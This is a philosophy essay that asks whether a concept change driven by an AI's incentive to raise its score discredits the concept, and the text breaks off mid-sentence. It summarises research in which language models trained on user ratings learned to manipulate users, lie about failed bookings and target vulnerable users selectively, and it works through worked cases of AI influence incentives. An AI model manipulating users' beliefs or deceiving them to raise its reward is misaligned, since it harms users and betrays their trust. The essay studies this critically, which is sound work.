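Lorenzini notes in *On Possibilising Genealogy* that philosophers who follow Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault have proposed genealogy as a basis for criticizing society. Srinivasan reads Nietzsche as concerned mainly with the effects of modern morality, though many readers take him to be arguing that our moral beliefs are false or unreliable. On her reading, he thinks modern morality holds back the exceptional people he calls "higher men", and that this effect helps explain why it arose and has lasted. She finds a similar interest in Foucault, who studied which practices our ways of describing people help to sustain, and how those in power use them.

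Philosophers often reply that a concept isn't to blame for its effects. In Srinivasan's example, the historian Samuel Moyn argued that talk of human rights helped to legitimate Western intervention in former colonies while inequality grew. The philosopher John Tasioulas answered that one might as well complain that justice and love have not done enough to change the world. He thought Moyn had confused what human rights demand with the fallible measures people take to meet them. Srinivasan thinks this answer misses Moyn's point that the effect partly explains why talk of human rights became so successful. If an effect helps explain a concept's success, it is more than an accident of how people have applied the concept.

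An effect can explain the concept that produces it if somebody introduced the concept for the sake of that effect, or if some process selects for things that have the effect, as natural selection does for hearts that pump blood. Srinivasan leaves open what the selecting process might be in social life. In the wellbeing example, training is a fairly clear candidate, since it makes replies more frequent when they score better. A critic can therefore say that the function of the assistant's loose replies is to raise the score, even if nobody intended it. Training alone doesn't explain why people took up the usage.

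Srinivasan also describes how representing people in a certain way can make them that way. If men expect women to be submissive and have the power to act on that expectation, women may become submissive. Something milder could happen to the lonely man. Once his neighbours treat having no complaint as the mark of a good life, mentioning his loneliness counts against him, so he keeps quiet and is classed as doing well. The number of people who fit the new concept would then grow partly because the concept was in use, and surveys would measure that growth accurately.

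### Whether the origin adds anything

This focus on function invites the objection that a concept's effects can discredit it, but its origin is irrelevant. Epstein (2010), in *History and the Critique of Social Concepts*, states this as a dilemma. If a practice with an ugly past does no harm now, its past is irrelevant. If it does harm now, we can find the harm by examining the present, so its past is redundant. On this view, if the new usage of "wellbeing" led to neglect of lonely people, that would be reason enough to reject it, whoever started it. If the usage harmed nobody, it wouldn't matter that a machine's score went up.

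Epstein allows that history can supply evidence. If people defend a voting district's odd boundaries as protecting minorities, but records show that the boundaries were meant to limit minority power, that is a good reason to look at them again. But he thinks such evidence is no different in kind from any other, and there is usually plenty of evidence about the present.

In the wellbeing example, evidence about the present is unusually hard to interpret. Epstein discusses a "nightmare" described by the philosopher Raymond Geuss, in which people are content only because something has kept them from forming desires they would otherwise have had. Epstein doubts that this happens to whole societies, since repressed people generally know that they are suffering, but he thinks smaller versions are common. Complaints are the ordinary sign that something is wrong with people's lives, and the new usage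 treats their absence as success. Researchers could still count the people who see nobody from one week to the next, but the figure wouldn't be bad news by the community's present standard.

Knowing why a concept spread also helps people predict what will happen when they try to fix it. Suppose the community becomes uneasy and adds a rule that someone who sees nobody all week isn't doing well, even if he doesn't complain. The rule would probably hold if the new usage had caught on by chance. But if it caught on because it raised the score, and the company is still training the assistant, the meaning of "seeing somebody" may loosen next, to include a chat with a delivery driver and later a chat with the assistant. People couldn't predict this from a list of the concept's present effects. The objector can fairly answer that the danger comes from an incentive that still exists, which is also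 a fact about the present. If the company had already shut the assistant down, there would be no further loosening to predict.

Trust poses a bigger problem for Epstein's dilemma. Hardly anyone studies a concept's effects before using it. People rely on the fact that others use it. The origin therefore matters in its own right, because whether others' use is good evidence depends on how it spread, and no amount of information about the concept's present effects will reveal that.

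This also defends premise 3 of the numbered argument, which still needed support because Joyce's advice concerned beliefs and the premise concerns confidence in a concept. Having confidence in a concept means letting it settle what one does. The night worker's neighbour has confidence in the new concept of wellbeing if she stops calling on him because he is "doing well". She needs some reason to think that sorting people this way serves her purpose in sorting them. Suppose her only reason was that everyone talks this way. If she learns that they do so because of a score that would have risen whether or not the sorting was any good, she no longer has a reason. She should at least look in on him before relying on the word again.

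The dilemma is still right that a concept's origin adds little to what people know about its merits once they have thoroughly examined its effects, using standards that the assistant has not influenced. The origin matters most before anyone has done that work, which is the situation for most concepts nearly all the time.

### What gives a concept its content

Epstein himself thinks history can be more than evidence. He distinguishes what a word means from what makes it mean that. "Water" refers to H2O. On one well-known theory, it does so because people long ago applied the word to samples of H2O, and later speakers inherited it from them. Those early speakers knew no chemistry, so speakers can be wrong about what their own words refer to, and they may have to investigate the past to find out. Epstein thinks this may be true of a phrase like "rehabilitated criminal".

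He also thinks that a deplorable history can be part of what makes a word the word it is. He calls a concept "vicious" if using it uncritically perpetuates oppression, and "rotten" if deplorable facts are essential to its having the meaning it has. Sigmund Freud claimed that the idea of justice grew out of childhood envy. Even if this is true, envy may only have caused the idea, and people may have made something good of it. But suppose people introduced the word "justice" by pointing to decisions that, unknown to them, were envious, and the nature of those decisions fixed the word's meaning. Envy would then be essential to that meaning, and the concept would be rotten.

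Epstein looks for a fact without which the word couldn't have had its meaning. He excludes facts that merely surround a concept. For example, the Nazis had the concept of a paperweight, but it would be absurd to think this discredits the concept.

By that standard, the new concept of wellbeing is probably not rotten. The assistant's incentive helped cause the change, but "doing well" could easily have come to mean "having no complaint" without an AI, perhaps through a popular book of advice.

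The answer might be different if people came to defer to the assistant, so that "doing well" meant whatever the assistant would describe as doing well. The assistant's incentive would shape its descriptions, and so would also shape the meaning of the phrase. Few people would be happy to learn that finding out whom this everyday phrase applied to might require studying how the company had trained the assistant.

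It is also unclear how bad a rotten concept is if it does no harm. Epstein compares "hysteric", a word that links irrational emotion with women. He thinks we should replace it even in a society that had ended the oppression of women. Many people would agree, but the insult is part of what that word means. The intuition is weaker where the deplorable facts lie further back, as with envy and justice. Epstein allows that people may have good reasons to keep using a rotten word. He also expects most rotten concepts to turn out to be vicious, in which case their effects are a reason to reject them anyway.

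### When the new sentences are true

Theories on which meaning depends on things outside the speaker's head create a further complication. Content externalism is roughly the thesis that you could have lived the same internal physical life and yet had beliefs with different contents (Frances 2016, *The Dual Concepts Objection to Content Externalism*). Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Someone there who was just like you on the inside would mean that other liquid by "water".

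Tyler Burge extended the thesis to social surroundings. In his example, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Since arthritis affects only joints, his belief is false. If his inner life had been the same but his community had also used "arthritis" for certain thigh ailments, the word would have stood for a different condition and his belief could have been true.

The two examples give different results when applied to the assistant. If "doing well" works like "water", its meaning depends on the kind of life people originally applied it to, and a whole community can be wrong about who has such a life. On this view, the 200 people who went quiet are not doing well, so the panel was wrong about 200 of the 700 people it picked. The community has acquired a false belief, and the arguments about beliefs are enough to address it.

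But even a word of this kind can change its meaning. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding, yet modern atlases are correct to use it for the island. And if "doing well" works like "arthritis" in Burge's example, the community's present usage determines what it means. Either way, once the new usage is well established, as the example assumes, "he is doing well" can be true of the night worker in the new sense.

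The critic then can't accuse anyone of saying something false, or even say that this year's speakers contradict last year's. "He is doing badly", said last year, and "he is doing well", said this year, may both be true of a man whose life has not changed. Someone who rereads her old diary may misunderstand it without noticing.

Speakers who disagree with the change lose the plainest words for objecting to it. Suppose one woman in the community keeps to the old standard and says that the night worker isn't doing well. If her words mean what the community means by them, as the words of Burge's patient do, her sentence is now false. To say what she has in mind, she must say that he isn't doing well in the old sense of the phrase, which is clumsy and makes her sound merely attached to an old way of talking.

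She should object to the change of concept. She can agree that 700 people are doing well in the new sense and 500 in the old sense, since both statements are true. She disputes that the new standard is better than the old one for deciding whom to visit, worry about or leave alone. The assistant's incentive would have been the same whichever standard was better for this purpose.

The critic has to compare one way of asking who needs help with another, because a community can't very well stop asking. The young woman, by contrast, could stop thinking in terms of chastity and put nothing in its place. The critic might lose the argument if respect for people's own verdicts turns out to matter more than she thought. Before she can use the assistant's incentive against the change, she also has to show that the incentive explains why people began to talk differently.

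## When a concept change is traceable to an AI's incentives

Premise 1 of the debunking argument is that people's usage of "wellbeing" changed because the change served the assistant's goals. A critic could be wrong about this even if the assistant's score rose. Perhaps the assistant never encouraged the new usage, and people got it from a popular book. Or perhaps the assistant encouraged it, but only because lonely people like to hear that they are doing well. The critic needs to specify exactly what the assistant stood to gain from the change, and then give evidence that this gain helped cause it.

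### What an influence incentive is

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines incentives of this kind with a causal diagram. The diagram contains the AI's decision, its score and whatever else matters, such as a user's opinions. An arrow runs from one item to another if the first directly affects the second. In the paper's example, a system chooses posts for a user to read and tries to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect his clicks directly, since he clicks on what interests him. They also affect his opinions, which affect what he clicks on. The system could therefore get more clicks by changing his opinions. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system might get more clicks by showing him posts that upset him.

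In the wellbeing example, two paths of arrows lead from the assistant's replies to the score, one through the users' lives and the other through the community's usage.

Everitt and colleagues call the incentive to use such a path an instrumental control incentive. Their definition compares two expected scores. The first is the expected score under an optimal policy, meaning a rule for choosing replies that achieves the highest possible expected score. The second is what the expected score would be if the community's usage were what some other replies would have produced, while everything else stayed as the policy made it. If the two differ for every optimal policy, the AI has an incentive to control the usage. In symbols, the condition is E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U], where U is the score, X is the usage, and X_d is the usage that the alternative replies d would have produced.

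Suppose the assistant's best policy loosened the usage and earned the assistant 700 points. If the usage had been the one that more careful replies would have produced, the panel would have picked only 500 of the same people. The two scores differ, so the assistant has an influence incentive. "Control" also covers keeping things as they are. If the community had been about to adopt a stricter usage, the assistant could have gained by preventing that, and the old concept would then have survived because of an AI's incentive.

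Everitt and colleagues prove that an incentive to control something is possible if and only if the diagram has a path from the AI's decision through that thing to the AI's score. An incentive is therefore fairly easy to rule out. For instance, fixing the meaning of "wellbeing" in advance would remove the arrow from the community's usage to the score. Showing that an incentive matters is harder, because the diagram doesn't show how strong it is. The path through usage might be worth 200 points or a small fraction of one. Someone also has to know that the arrows are right. In the example, the company's documents would confirm the arrow from usage to score, but the arrow from the assistant's replies to a whole community's usage is much more doubtful.

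The definition leaves out side effects. Suppose that long conversations with the assistant also make people value politeness more, and that the panel pays no attention to politeness. The assistant then has no incentive to change people's view of politeness, even if it reliably does so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, on which an AI has an incentive to influence people whenever every best policy makes their judgements develop differently from how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. That could include the change in people's view of politeness. The debunking argument needs the narrower definition, because premise 1 requires that the change served the assistant's goals.

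### Having an incentive, acting on it and succeeding

Whether an AI has an influence incentive depends on what the best policies would gain, and the AI may actually be following a much worse policy. *The Reasons that Agents Act (2024)* distinguishes this incentive from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome is a means to a better score. An AI therefore can't have intended to change a concept unless it had an incentive to do so, though it can have the incentive without the intention.

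Training can fail to exploit an incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. In theory, manipulation should be more rewarding in a longer conversation, because there is more time to benefit from it. But when they trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase noticeably compared with training over one or two steps. They concluded that their method was not good enough at finding the best policy.

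The wellbeing example has a similar difficulty, because a single reply has almost no effect on how a whole community talks. If the company's training compares individual replies by what happens soon afterwards, a tiny gain that arrives years later will hardly affect it. If the company also rewards return visits, training might favor telling users that they are doing well, because users who hear this come back more often. Loose replies would then become common because users like them, and the new usage would be a side effect that happened to raise the panel's count. Premise 1 would be false as it stands, though a critic could make a similar argument about the company's wish to please its users.

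For premise 1 to be true, training has to respond to the effect of the assistant's usage on the panel. This could happen if the company ran slightly different versions of the assistant in different towns, each with its own panel, and kept whichever version scored best. In a town where the assistant happened to use "doing well" loosely, people would adopt the habit, the panel would pick more of them, and the company would copy that version elsewhere, even if nobody there knew why it had scored well.

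Even then the assistant might fail. People might find its replies glib and go on talking as before.

### The conspiracy theorist and the personal trainer

An AI can have a strong incentive to influence someone who would initially object to the influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an AI that can, at each step, either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI leaves him alone for one step, he goes back to his old self. The AI's objective is to maximize the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step.

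| Number of steps | Total if the AI always influences Bob | Total if it always does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

If the AI plans for only one or two steps, it does best to leave Bob alone. If it plans for three or more, its best policy is to influence him every time. If the original Bob could rate all ten acts of influence, he would give them a total of −1,000, while the conspiracy theorist he becomes would give them 1,000. The AI's total is 800 because the original Bob rates the first act and the conspiracy theorist rates the other nine.

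Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases where a person's change can't be undone. If the changed person would give a higher average rating in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, then the best policy for an AI that plans far enough ahead is to influence her.

The assistant in the wellbeing example gains in much the same way, since the later panels consist of people who have adopted the new usage. The change may also put it at a disadvantage at first. If the loose replies initially annoy people, a company that compares its towns after one month will drop the loose version, while one that waits two years may keep it. Restricting AI systems to short-term goals would not prevent all harmful influence, because some influence brings an immediate benefit and does its damage later. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the reader's trust in the site,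 so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it every time.

Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once exercise has given her energy, she rates further nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. She even approves of being nudged in the future when she is tired and won't want it. The AI's best policy is again to influence her at every step, but this time many people would welcome the influence. They might hesitate, since Diana may have every right to stay on the sofa, but few would equate the trainer with the AI that gave Bob his conspiracy theories.

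The two cases have the same mathematical structure, so any rule based only on that structure must give the same result for both. Someone could object that a fuller description would distinguish them, because Bob's new beliefs are probably false and Diana's health has probably improved. Carroll and colleagues accept that the mathematical description is incomplete, but they doubt that anyone could in practice get everything relevant into people's ratings. Both sides can agree that the AI's incentive is not what makes Diana's case better.

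A critic can't infer that a concept change is bad just because an AI had an incentive to cause it. Suppose people in the community had never described an unmarried woman as doing well, however good her life was. Dropping this prejudice would also have raised the assistant's score. The assistant would have had the same kind of incentive, but the new concept would have been better than the old one.

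The comparison does support premise 2, that a concept's usefulness to the assistant is no sign of its merit. Diana's later enthusiasm is poor evidence that the nudges were good for her, because the nudges produced it, just as the conspiracy theories produced Bob's. We think well of the trainer because we already know that exercise tends to do people good. Diana's approval may deserve more weight than Bob's because exercise helps people think clearly and conspiracy theories don't, but that is also something we know about exercise from other evidence. Similarly, people's satisfaction with the new usage of "wellbeing" is weak evidence in its favor until we have some other reason to think they are good judges of it.

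### Four ways an AI could change a concept

An AI might plan a change in a concept, or training might give it a habit that causes the change without any plan. The change might also be a by-product of so many people using AI, or it might follow from a developer's decision. These origins have different consequences for premise 1, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

Most people would perhaps first imagine that the assistant planned the change. It would work out that a looser usage of "doing well" would raise its score, and would try to spread that usage. Premise 1 would then clearly be true. The assistant would have a reason to choose a usage that people wouldn't see through, so its choice would depend on how good the concept seemed to them, but not on how good it was.

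Williams and colleagues found something that resembles planning in a model that had learned to encourage some users in harmful behaviour during therapy-style conversations. When they let the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified this encouragement by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and it quite often showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. But the training had not included written reasoning, so the model had acquired the habit before it wrote any justification for it. Earlier research had also found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. Williams and colleagues therefore drew no firm conclusion about intent. The model's behaviour was aimed at pleasing particular users, and nothing in its reasoning was about changing the meaning of a word.

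The same experiments give much better evidence that training can select a habit without a plan. Williams and colleagues set up four kinds of conversation: therapy, booking a ticket, advice about a risky action, and politics. In each, another language model played the user and rated the replies. They then repeatedly trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. This method only makes well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Within a few rounds, models that had started out almost entirely well behaved were telling users that a failed booking had gone through.

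The habits could be selective. In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and kept giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harmful behaviour. When they removed conversations that another model had judged harmful, the booking model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling instead. This fits the worry that if a community added another condition to "doing well", the meaning of that condition would soon loosen too. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour reduced the harm only slightly, but improved the models' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A company that ran such tests on its assistant could easily miss the harm.

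One of their set-ups comes fairly close to Bob's case. Simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings in the rest of the conversation, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks to get more of them to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. In all their experiments, the users were simulated, the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the largest model tested, with 27 billion parameters, was small even for 2024. The experiments support the claim that a model with an incentive will act on it, but they provide no evidence that a habit of this kind can change how a community uses a word.

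Researchers have measured how mass use of language models affects the language of large populations, but these effects don't seem to require the AI to have any incentive. Liapis and Panagopoulos collect several of the measurements. Kobak and colleagues compared the vocabulary of biomedical abstracts with what earlier trends would have predicted, and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts published in 2024. Liang and colleagues estimated that models may have substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text of peer reviews for several AI conferences. They also estimated that by late 2024 models had helped write about 14 per cent of the text of United Nations press releases and up to 24 per cent of the text of corporate ones.

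These figures concern text that people wrote with a model's help. Yakura and colleagues studied speech, where nobody pastes in a model's words. Like *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, they found that typical AI words had become more frequent in unscripted talk. They also found that people started using words typical of a chatbot after only brief exposure.

None of these studies suggests that anyone's score depended on the words. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, such shifts are side effects, because no path leads from a word's frequency to an AI's objective. Premise 1 would be false of a concept change that came about this way. The critic could still argue that the change was insensitive to the concept's merits, but she would have to do so without appealing to an incentive.

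A by-product can still be large. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that small changes accumulate if people keep taking phrases from the same stock and go on using them. Suppose AI phrasings replace 2 per cent of a field's remaining human phrasings every month. Nobody would notice one month's change, but after five years about 70 per cent of the field's phrasings would come from AI.

People sometimes resist a word when they learn where it came from. Geng and Trotta found that "delve" became much rarer in scientific abstracts after it became notorious as a word ChatGPT often used, and they think researchers had changed how they selected and edited ChatGPT's output. This looks like an everyday debunking argument, though perhaps not a very good one, since "delve" was as useful as ever and researchers may have dropped it to avoid looking lazy.

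Developers can also change a concept through decisions about what an AI offers people. As Liapis and Panagopoulos note, people can't pick up a wording from a model that never proposes it. They cite findings that training on human feedback makes a model's output less varied, and that the opinions models express match those of some social groups better than others. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, a one-sided writing assistant shifted people's attitudes. The case that what an AI offers can also change concepts is so far mainly theoretical.

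If a developer made the choice, the critic must examine the developer's reasons. The company in the wellbeing example might have told its assistant to describe everyone without complaints as doing well because reassured customers keep paying. The critic could then make the same argument about the company's revenue that she would have made about the assistant's score. But the company might have adopted the new usage from a group of doctors and patients who had compared it carefully with the old one. Its decision would then have depended on the concept's merits, and her argument would fail.

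In practice these origins will overlap. In the example, the company chose the objective, training selected the loose replies, and users spread the new usage by copying one another. The critic has to show that the usage would have changed less, or not at all, if the change had not raised the score, but she doesn't have to decide which of the three was responsible.

### Measuring the AI's contribution

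To show this, she needs to know what the community's language would have been like if people had not taken up any machine-generated material. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this the counterfactual baseline. The change attributable to AI is the difference between this baseline and the language people actually use. It depends on how much AI material people take up, how much of it lasts, and how far it differs from what they would have said anyway.

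Researchers can't observe the baseline, so they have to estimate it. They can extend trends from before people had AI, as Kobak and colleagues did with vocabulary. They can also compare places that adopted it at different times or to different degrees, or use a weighted average of several places as the comparison. If the change is just as large in places with little AI use, or began before anyone used AI, AI probably didn't cause it.

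To support premise 1, the critic needs to compare places with AI, places without it, and a place where people use an AI that lacks the incentive. Comparing only the first two would leave open whether the incentive mattered. Suppose that before the change, a panel reads descriptions of 1,000 lives and picks 500 of them as doing well. Some years later, researchers show the same descriptions to panels in three similar towns.

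| Town | Descriptions the panel picks |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 560 |
| Assistant whose objective fixes the old meaning of "wellbeing" | 590 |
| Assistant whose objective follows current usage | 700 |

The descriptions are the same as before, so any rise comes from a change in how people judge them. The rise is 60 in the town without an assistant, perhaps because of the popular book. Using an assistant that gains nothing from the new usage adds another 30 as a by-product. The remaining 110 of the 200 seem to come from the incentive, and only that part of the change satisfies premise 1.

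The calculation assumes that the towns started out alike, that the separate effects can be added together, and that people in one town don't pick up the new usage from people in another. If the usage does spread between towns, the town without an assistant will change too, and the AI's contribution will look smaller than it is. This problem will probably get worse as AI spreads, since fewer places will be free of its influence and trends from before its arrival will be less informative about the present.

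The same method can reveal an AI's influence on a concept that has not changed. If people in towns without the assistant became stricter about what counts as "doing well" while people in towns with it did not, the assistant may have prevented a change.

But comparing usage with a baseline measures influence, not which usage is better. An advertising campaign worse than anything the assistant did might have changed how the first 60 descriptions were classified. Whether developers should also build such a baseline into an AI's goals is a separate question.

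### How a usage takes hold

Liapis and Panagopoulos hold that an AI, however much text it produces, affects a community's language only if people take up what it produces and keep using it. They also expect some kinds of uptake to matter far more than others. A phrase that a teacher borrows for one student's report will probably be forgotten, but if the school puts it into the criteria for marking essays, every student has to take it into account.

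Something similar could happen to "doing well". Suppose a clinic adopts a form on which nurses must write "doing well" for any patient who reports no complaints. The nurses may never have spoken to the assistant, and the form will keep the new usage going even if the company shuts the assistant down. The form would then explain why the usage persists, even though the assistant's incentive explains how it began. This wouldn't make premise 1 false, since that premise is about the change. Nor would it independently support the new usage, unless someone at the clinic had checked whether patients who report no complaints really are all right.

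People also lose track of where a usage came from. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this provenance laundering. Once the night worker's neighbour has picked up the new way of talking, people who hear her assume it is her own. They know she is honest and has no reason to flatter anyone, so they see no need to be careful. She may eventually forget that she ever talked differently. Labelling a document as AI-written doesn't help much, because people keep using its phrases long after they have forgotten the document.

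This creates a practical problem for the debunking argument, according to which people should withdraw their confidence once they learn where a concept came from. The neighbour can't learn where hers came from by examining her memory. From the comparison between towns, she might learn that the incentive accounts for 110 of the 200 changed judgements, but not whether her own judgement of the night worker is among them. Similarly, doctors can know what share of lung cancer smoking causes without being certain that it caused a particular patient's disease. Still, if more than half of such changes come from the assistant's incentive, the neighbour has some reason to check her own.

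When the origin of a usage is lost, we also can't tell whether AI helps keep it in use. If people would have used a phrase just as often without AI, a comparison with the baseline shows no difference, even if they now get the phrase mainly from AI. Only a record of where they got it would reveal AI's role, and people don't keep such records.

### From words to concepts

Most of the measured effects concern single words, and a change in word use is far from a change in what people count as doing well. Liapis and Panagopoulos arrange the possible effects on a ladder, with words at the bottom. Above them are stock phrases and genre conventions, then the ways people frame a subject and argue about it, and at the top the distinctions they draw and the inferences they accept. The wellbeing example belongs at the top because people in it have stopped distinguishing contentment from doing well and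 have begun to infer that a man without complaints needs no help.

The evidence gets thinner as we move up from words to phrases and forms, and then to framing and argument. Liapis and Panagopoulos consider it substantial for words, at least in English, and emerging for phrases and forms. For example, Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. The evidence on framing and argument includes controlled experiments. In one, Doshi and Hauser found that people with access to AI ideas wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but that were more alike. Such experiments usually cover a single session, so they don't show whether people would write differently a month later without the AI.

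Liapis and Panagopoulos report no evidence yet that AI has changed a community's concepts, meaning the distinctions it draws or the inferences it accepts, let alone that AI did so because the change raised a score. Premise 1 therefore remains a hypothesis for every real concept. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, though, because such a change would be difficult to detect and few researchers seem to have looked for one.

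Liapis and Panagopoulos suggest looking for changes in the definitions that institutions write down, and for shifts over time in the words that appear near an important term. The second method could mislead, since "wellbeing" might begin to appear near "night shift" only because more people were working nights. Asking people to judge the same descriptions of lives year after year would avoid that problem. Researchers could also ask people whether "He never complains, but he isn't doing well" sounds like a mistaken opinion or a misuse of words. If AI vocabulary kept spreading while people's answers to such questions stayed the same, that would be good evidence that its influence was shallow.

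A successful study of this kind would still not explain why people accepted the new usage. The figures from the towns in the example could be the same whether people had adopted it without thinking or had been convinced by an argument the assistant gave for it.

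## Whether good arguments rescue a change with a suspect origin

Suppose the assistant did give people a respectable argument. When a user worried about a friend who worked nights and saw nobody, the assistant pointed out that he had never complained and that it would be presumptuous to overrule his own view of his life. If this convinced people, a defender of the new usage can say that the assistant's incentive no longer matters, because people should judge an argument on its merits.

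The defence depends on whether the argument persuaded people, hid some other cause, or occurred to them only after the change.

### Three roles for an argument

People often have a good reason for a belief but hold the belief because of something else. In epistemology, the basing relation is the link between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it (*The Epistemic Basing Relation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, draw a related distinction between having justification to believe something and justifiedly believing it.

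The distinction also applies to concepts, if we take a person's basis for a concept to be whatever makes her willing to let it decide what she does. Suppose three neighbours now say that the night worker is doing well and have stopped visiting him.

Ana heard the argument about presumption from the assistant and thought it over before changing how she talks, so the critic can't accuse her of merely going along with everyone else. The critic can only ask why Ana heard that argument and what she didn't hear.

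Ben picked up the new usage by hearing it a hundred times, and he gives the argument about presumption when somebody challenges him. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a guide to the literature on basing, describes a more extreme case, Jessie, whose brain lesion gives her groundless beliefs. The lesion is a reason why she has the beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for them. Ben does have a reason available, but his confidence in the new concept isn't based on it. The critic can therefore say that his confidence is unjustified as it stands, but not that nothing justifies the concept.

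Clara also picked up the usage by repetition. After learning about the assistant's score, she asked whether anything supported the new concept. She came up with the argument about presumption herself and now relies on it. As in Kahane's example of Marx and the skin disease, the origin doesn't discredit her present reason unless it also steered her search for one. Longworth (2021), in *Vindicating Reasons*, traces a common mistake about such cases to the assumption that any reason for having a belief must also have been a reason for forming it.

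It is hard to tell Ana's case from Ben's, partly because philosophers disagree about what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists several accounts. If the argument only has to seem like a good reason to the believer, Ben's belief is based on it, since he sincerely thinks it is one. On a dispositional account, it depends on whether he would revise or give up the belief if he lost the reason. We could test this by pointing out to both neighbours that a man who reports no complaint may never have judged his life as a whole. If Ana reconsiders while Ben just looks for another argument, his belief was probably not based on the first one. The test can mislead, because Ana might also keep the usage if she had a second good reason for it.

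Researchers could run the same test on a community by showing a random half of its users a refutation of the argument. If those users kept talking the same way as the others, the argument probably contributed little to the change, however often people repeated it.

### The case for rescue

Ana's case is the most favourable to the new usage. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky 2007) gives the reason for thinking that her argument rescues it. In its example, Barry is a famous geologist and Charles is a teenager with a long arrest record. If each only asserts something surprising about rocks, a listener will reasonably trust Barry far more. But if each gives a full technical case, and the cases are equally good and the references check out, Barry has at most a slight advantage left.

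Yudkowsky explains this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. When it runs, the pavement is slippery with probability 0.9. If you know only that it is night, the probability of a slippery pavement is 0.09. Once you know that the sprinkler is on, however, learning that it is night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. The sprinkler "screens off" the night. In the same way, an expert's opinion bears on the truth only by way of the arguments that moved the expert, so someone who has the arguments can set the opinion aside:

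P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The defender of the new usage can apply this to a suspect source as easily as to an expert. A proof is still valid if a bribed mathematician found it. If Ana can read and follow the assistant's argument, the assistant's score should be as irrelevant as Charles's arrest record.

Yudkowsky adds that the listener must be able to understand the argument, since otherwise she is still relying on the speaker. He also says she can't disregard authority entirely, because a good authority is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence someone considered doesn't reveal what they missed. This makes only a small difference with an honest geologist, but it can make a large one with a source whose conclusion was fixed in advance.

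### Filtered arguments

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) discusses a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He says only true things, but he chooses which ones to say. *The Bottom Line*, an earlier essay in the series, contrasts the arguer, whose conclusion depends on which owner paid him more, with a curious inquirer, who examines the box before writing down a conclusion. The inquirer's conclusion therefore depends on what is in the box.

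How evidence is selected can greatly change what we should conclude from it. In Yudkowsky's example, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely at first. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads now depends on how he chose which flips to report. It is 89 per cent if he picked those three before looking, and 59 per cent if he reports three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three. If he reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is only 6 per cent.

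The same reasoning applies to arguments for a concept. Suppose that, before hearing any argument, Ana gives even odds that the new concept of wellbeing is better than the old one. She then hears an argument that seems strong to her, but she hasn't checked it yet. The figures that follow are invented.

An argument for the new concept is informative if it comes from a candid source, someone who looks into the question and reports what she finds. Suppose she offers a strong argument with probability 0.8 if the concept is better and 0.2 if it isn't. When she offers one, the probability that the concept is better rises from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80.

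The assistant's training, by contrast, has favoured whatever gets the new usage accepted, so in effect the assistant searches until it finds a strong argument. It finds one with probability 0.98 if the new concept is better and 0.90 if it isn't. Once she hears the argument, the probability that the concept is better is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90) = 0.52, hardly higher than before.

These figures reflect the assistant's skill as well as its motive. A less able advocate with the same motive might find a strong argument for a better concept nine times in ten, but for a worse one only half the time. If she found one, the probability that the concept is better would rise to 0.64. So when two sources are equally set on a conclusion, a strong argument from the more skilled one is weaker evidence for it.

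Ana would learn more if the assistant offered only weak arguments. The probability of that is 0.02 if the concept is better and 0.10 if it isn't, so her probability that the concept is better would drop to 0.17. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, argues that a weak argument can count against its conclusion when it comes from someone who should have offered their best. In the discussion below his own essay on filtered evidence, Yudkowsky describes a listener whose confidence rises with each point the clever arguer makes, then drops sharply when the arguer stops, because he evidently has no more. Listeners wouldn't get that clue from an assistant that could keep producing arguments indefinitely.

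Now suppose that other people look for objections to the new concept without any help from the assistant. They find no serious objection with probability 0.9 if the concept is better and 0.3 if it isn't. If they find none, the probability that it is better becomes

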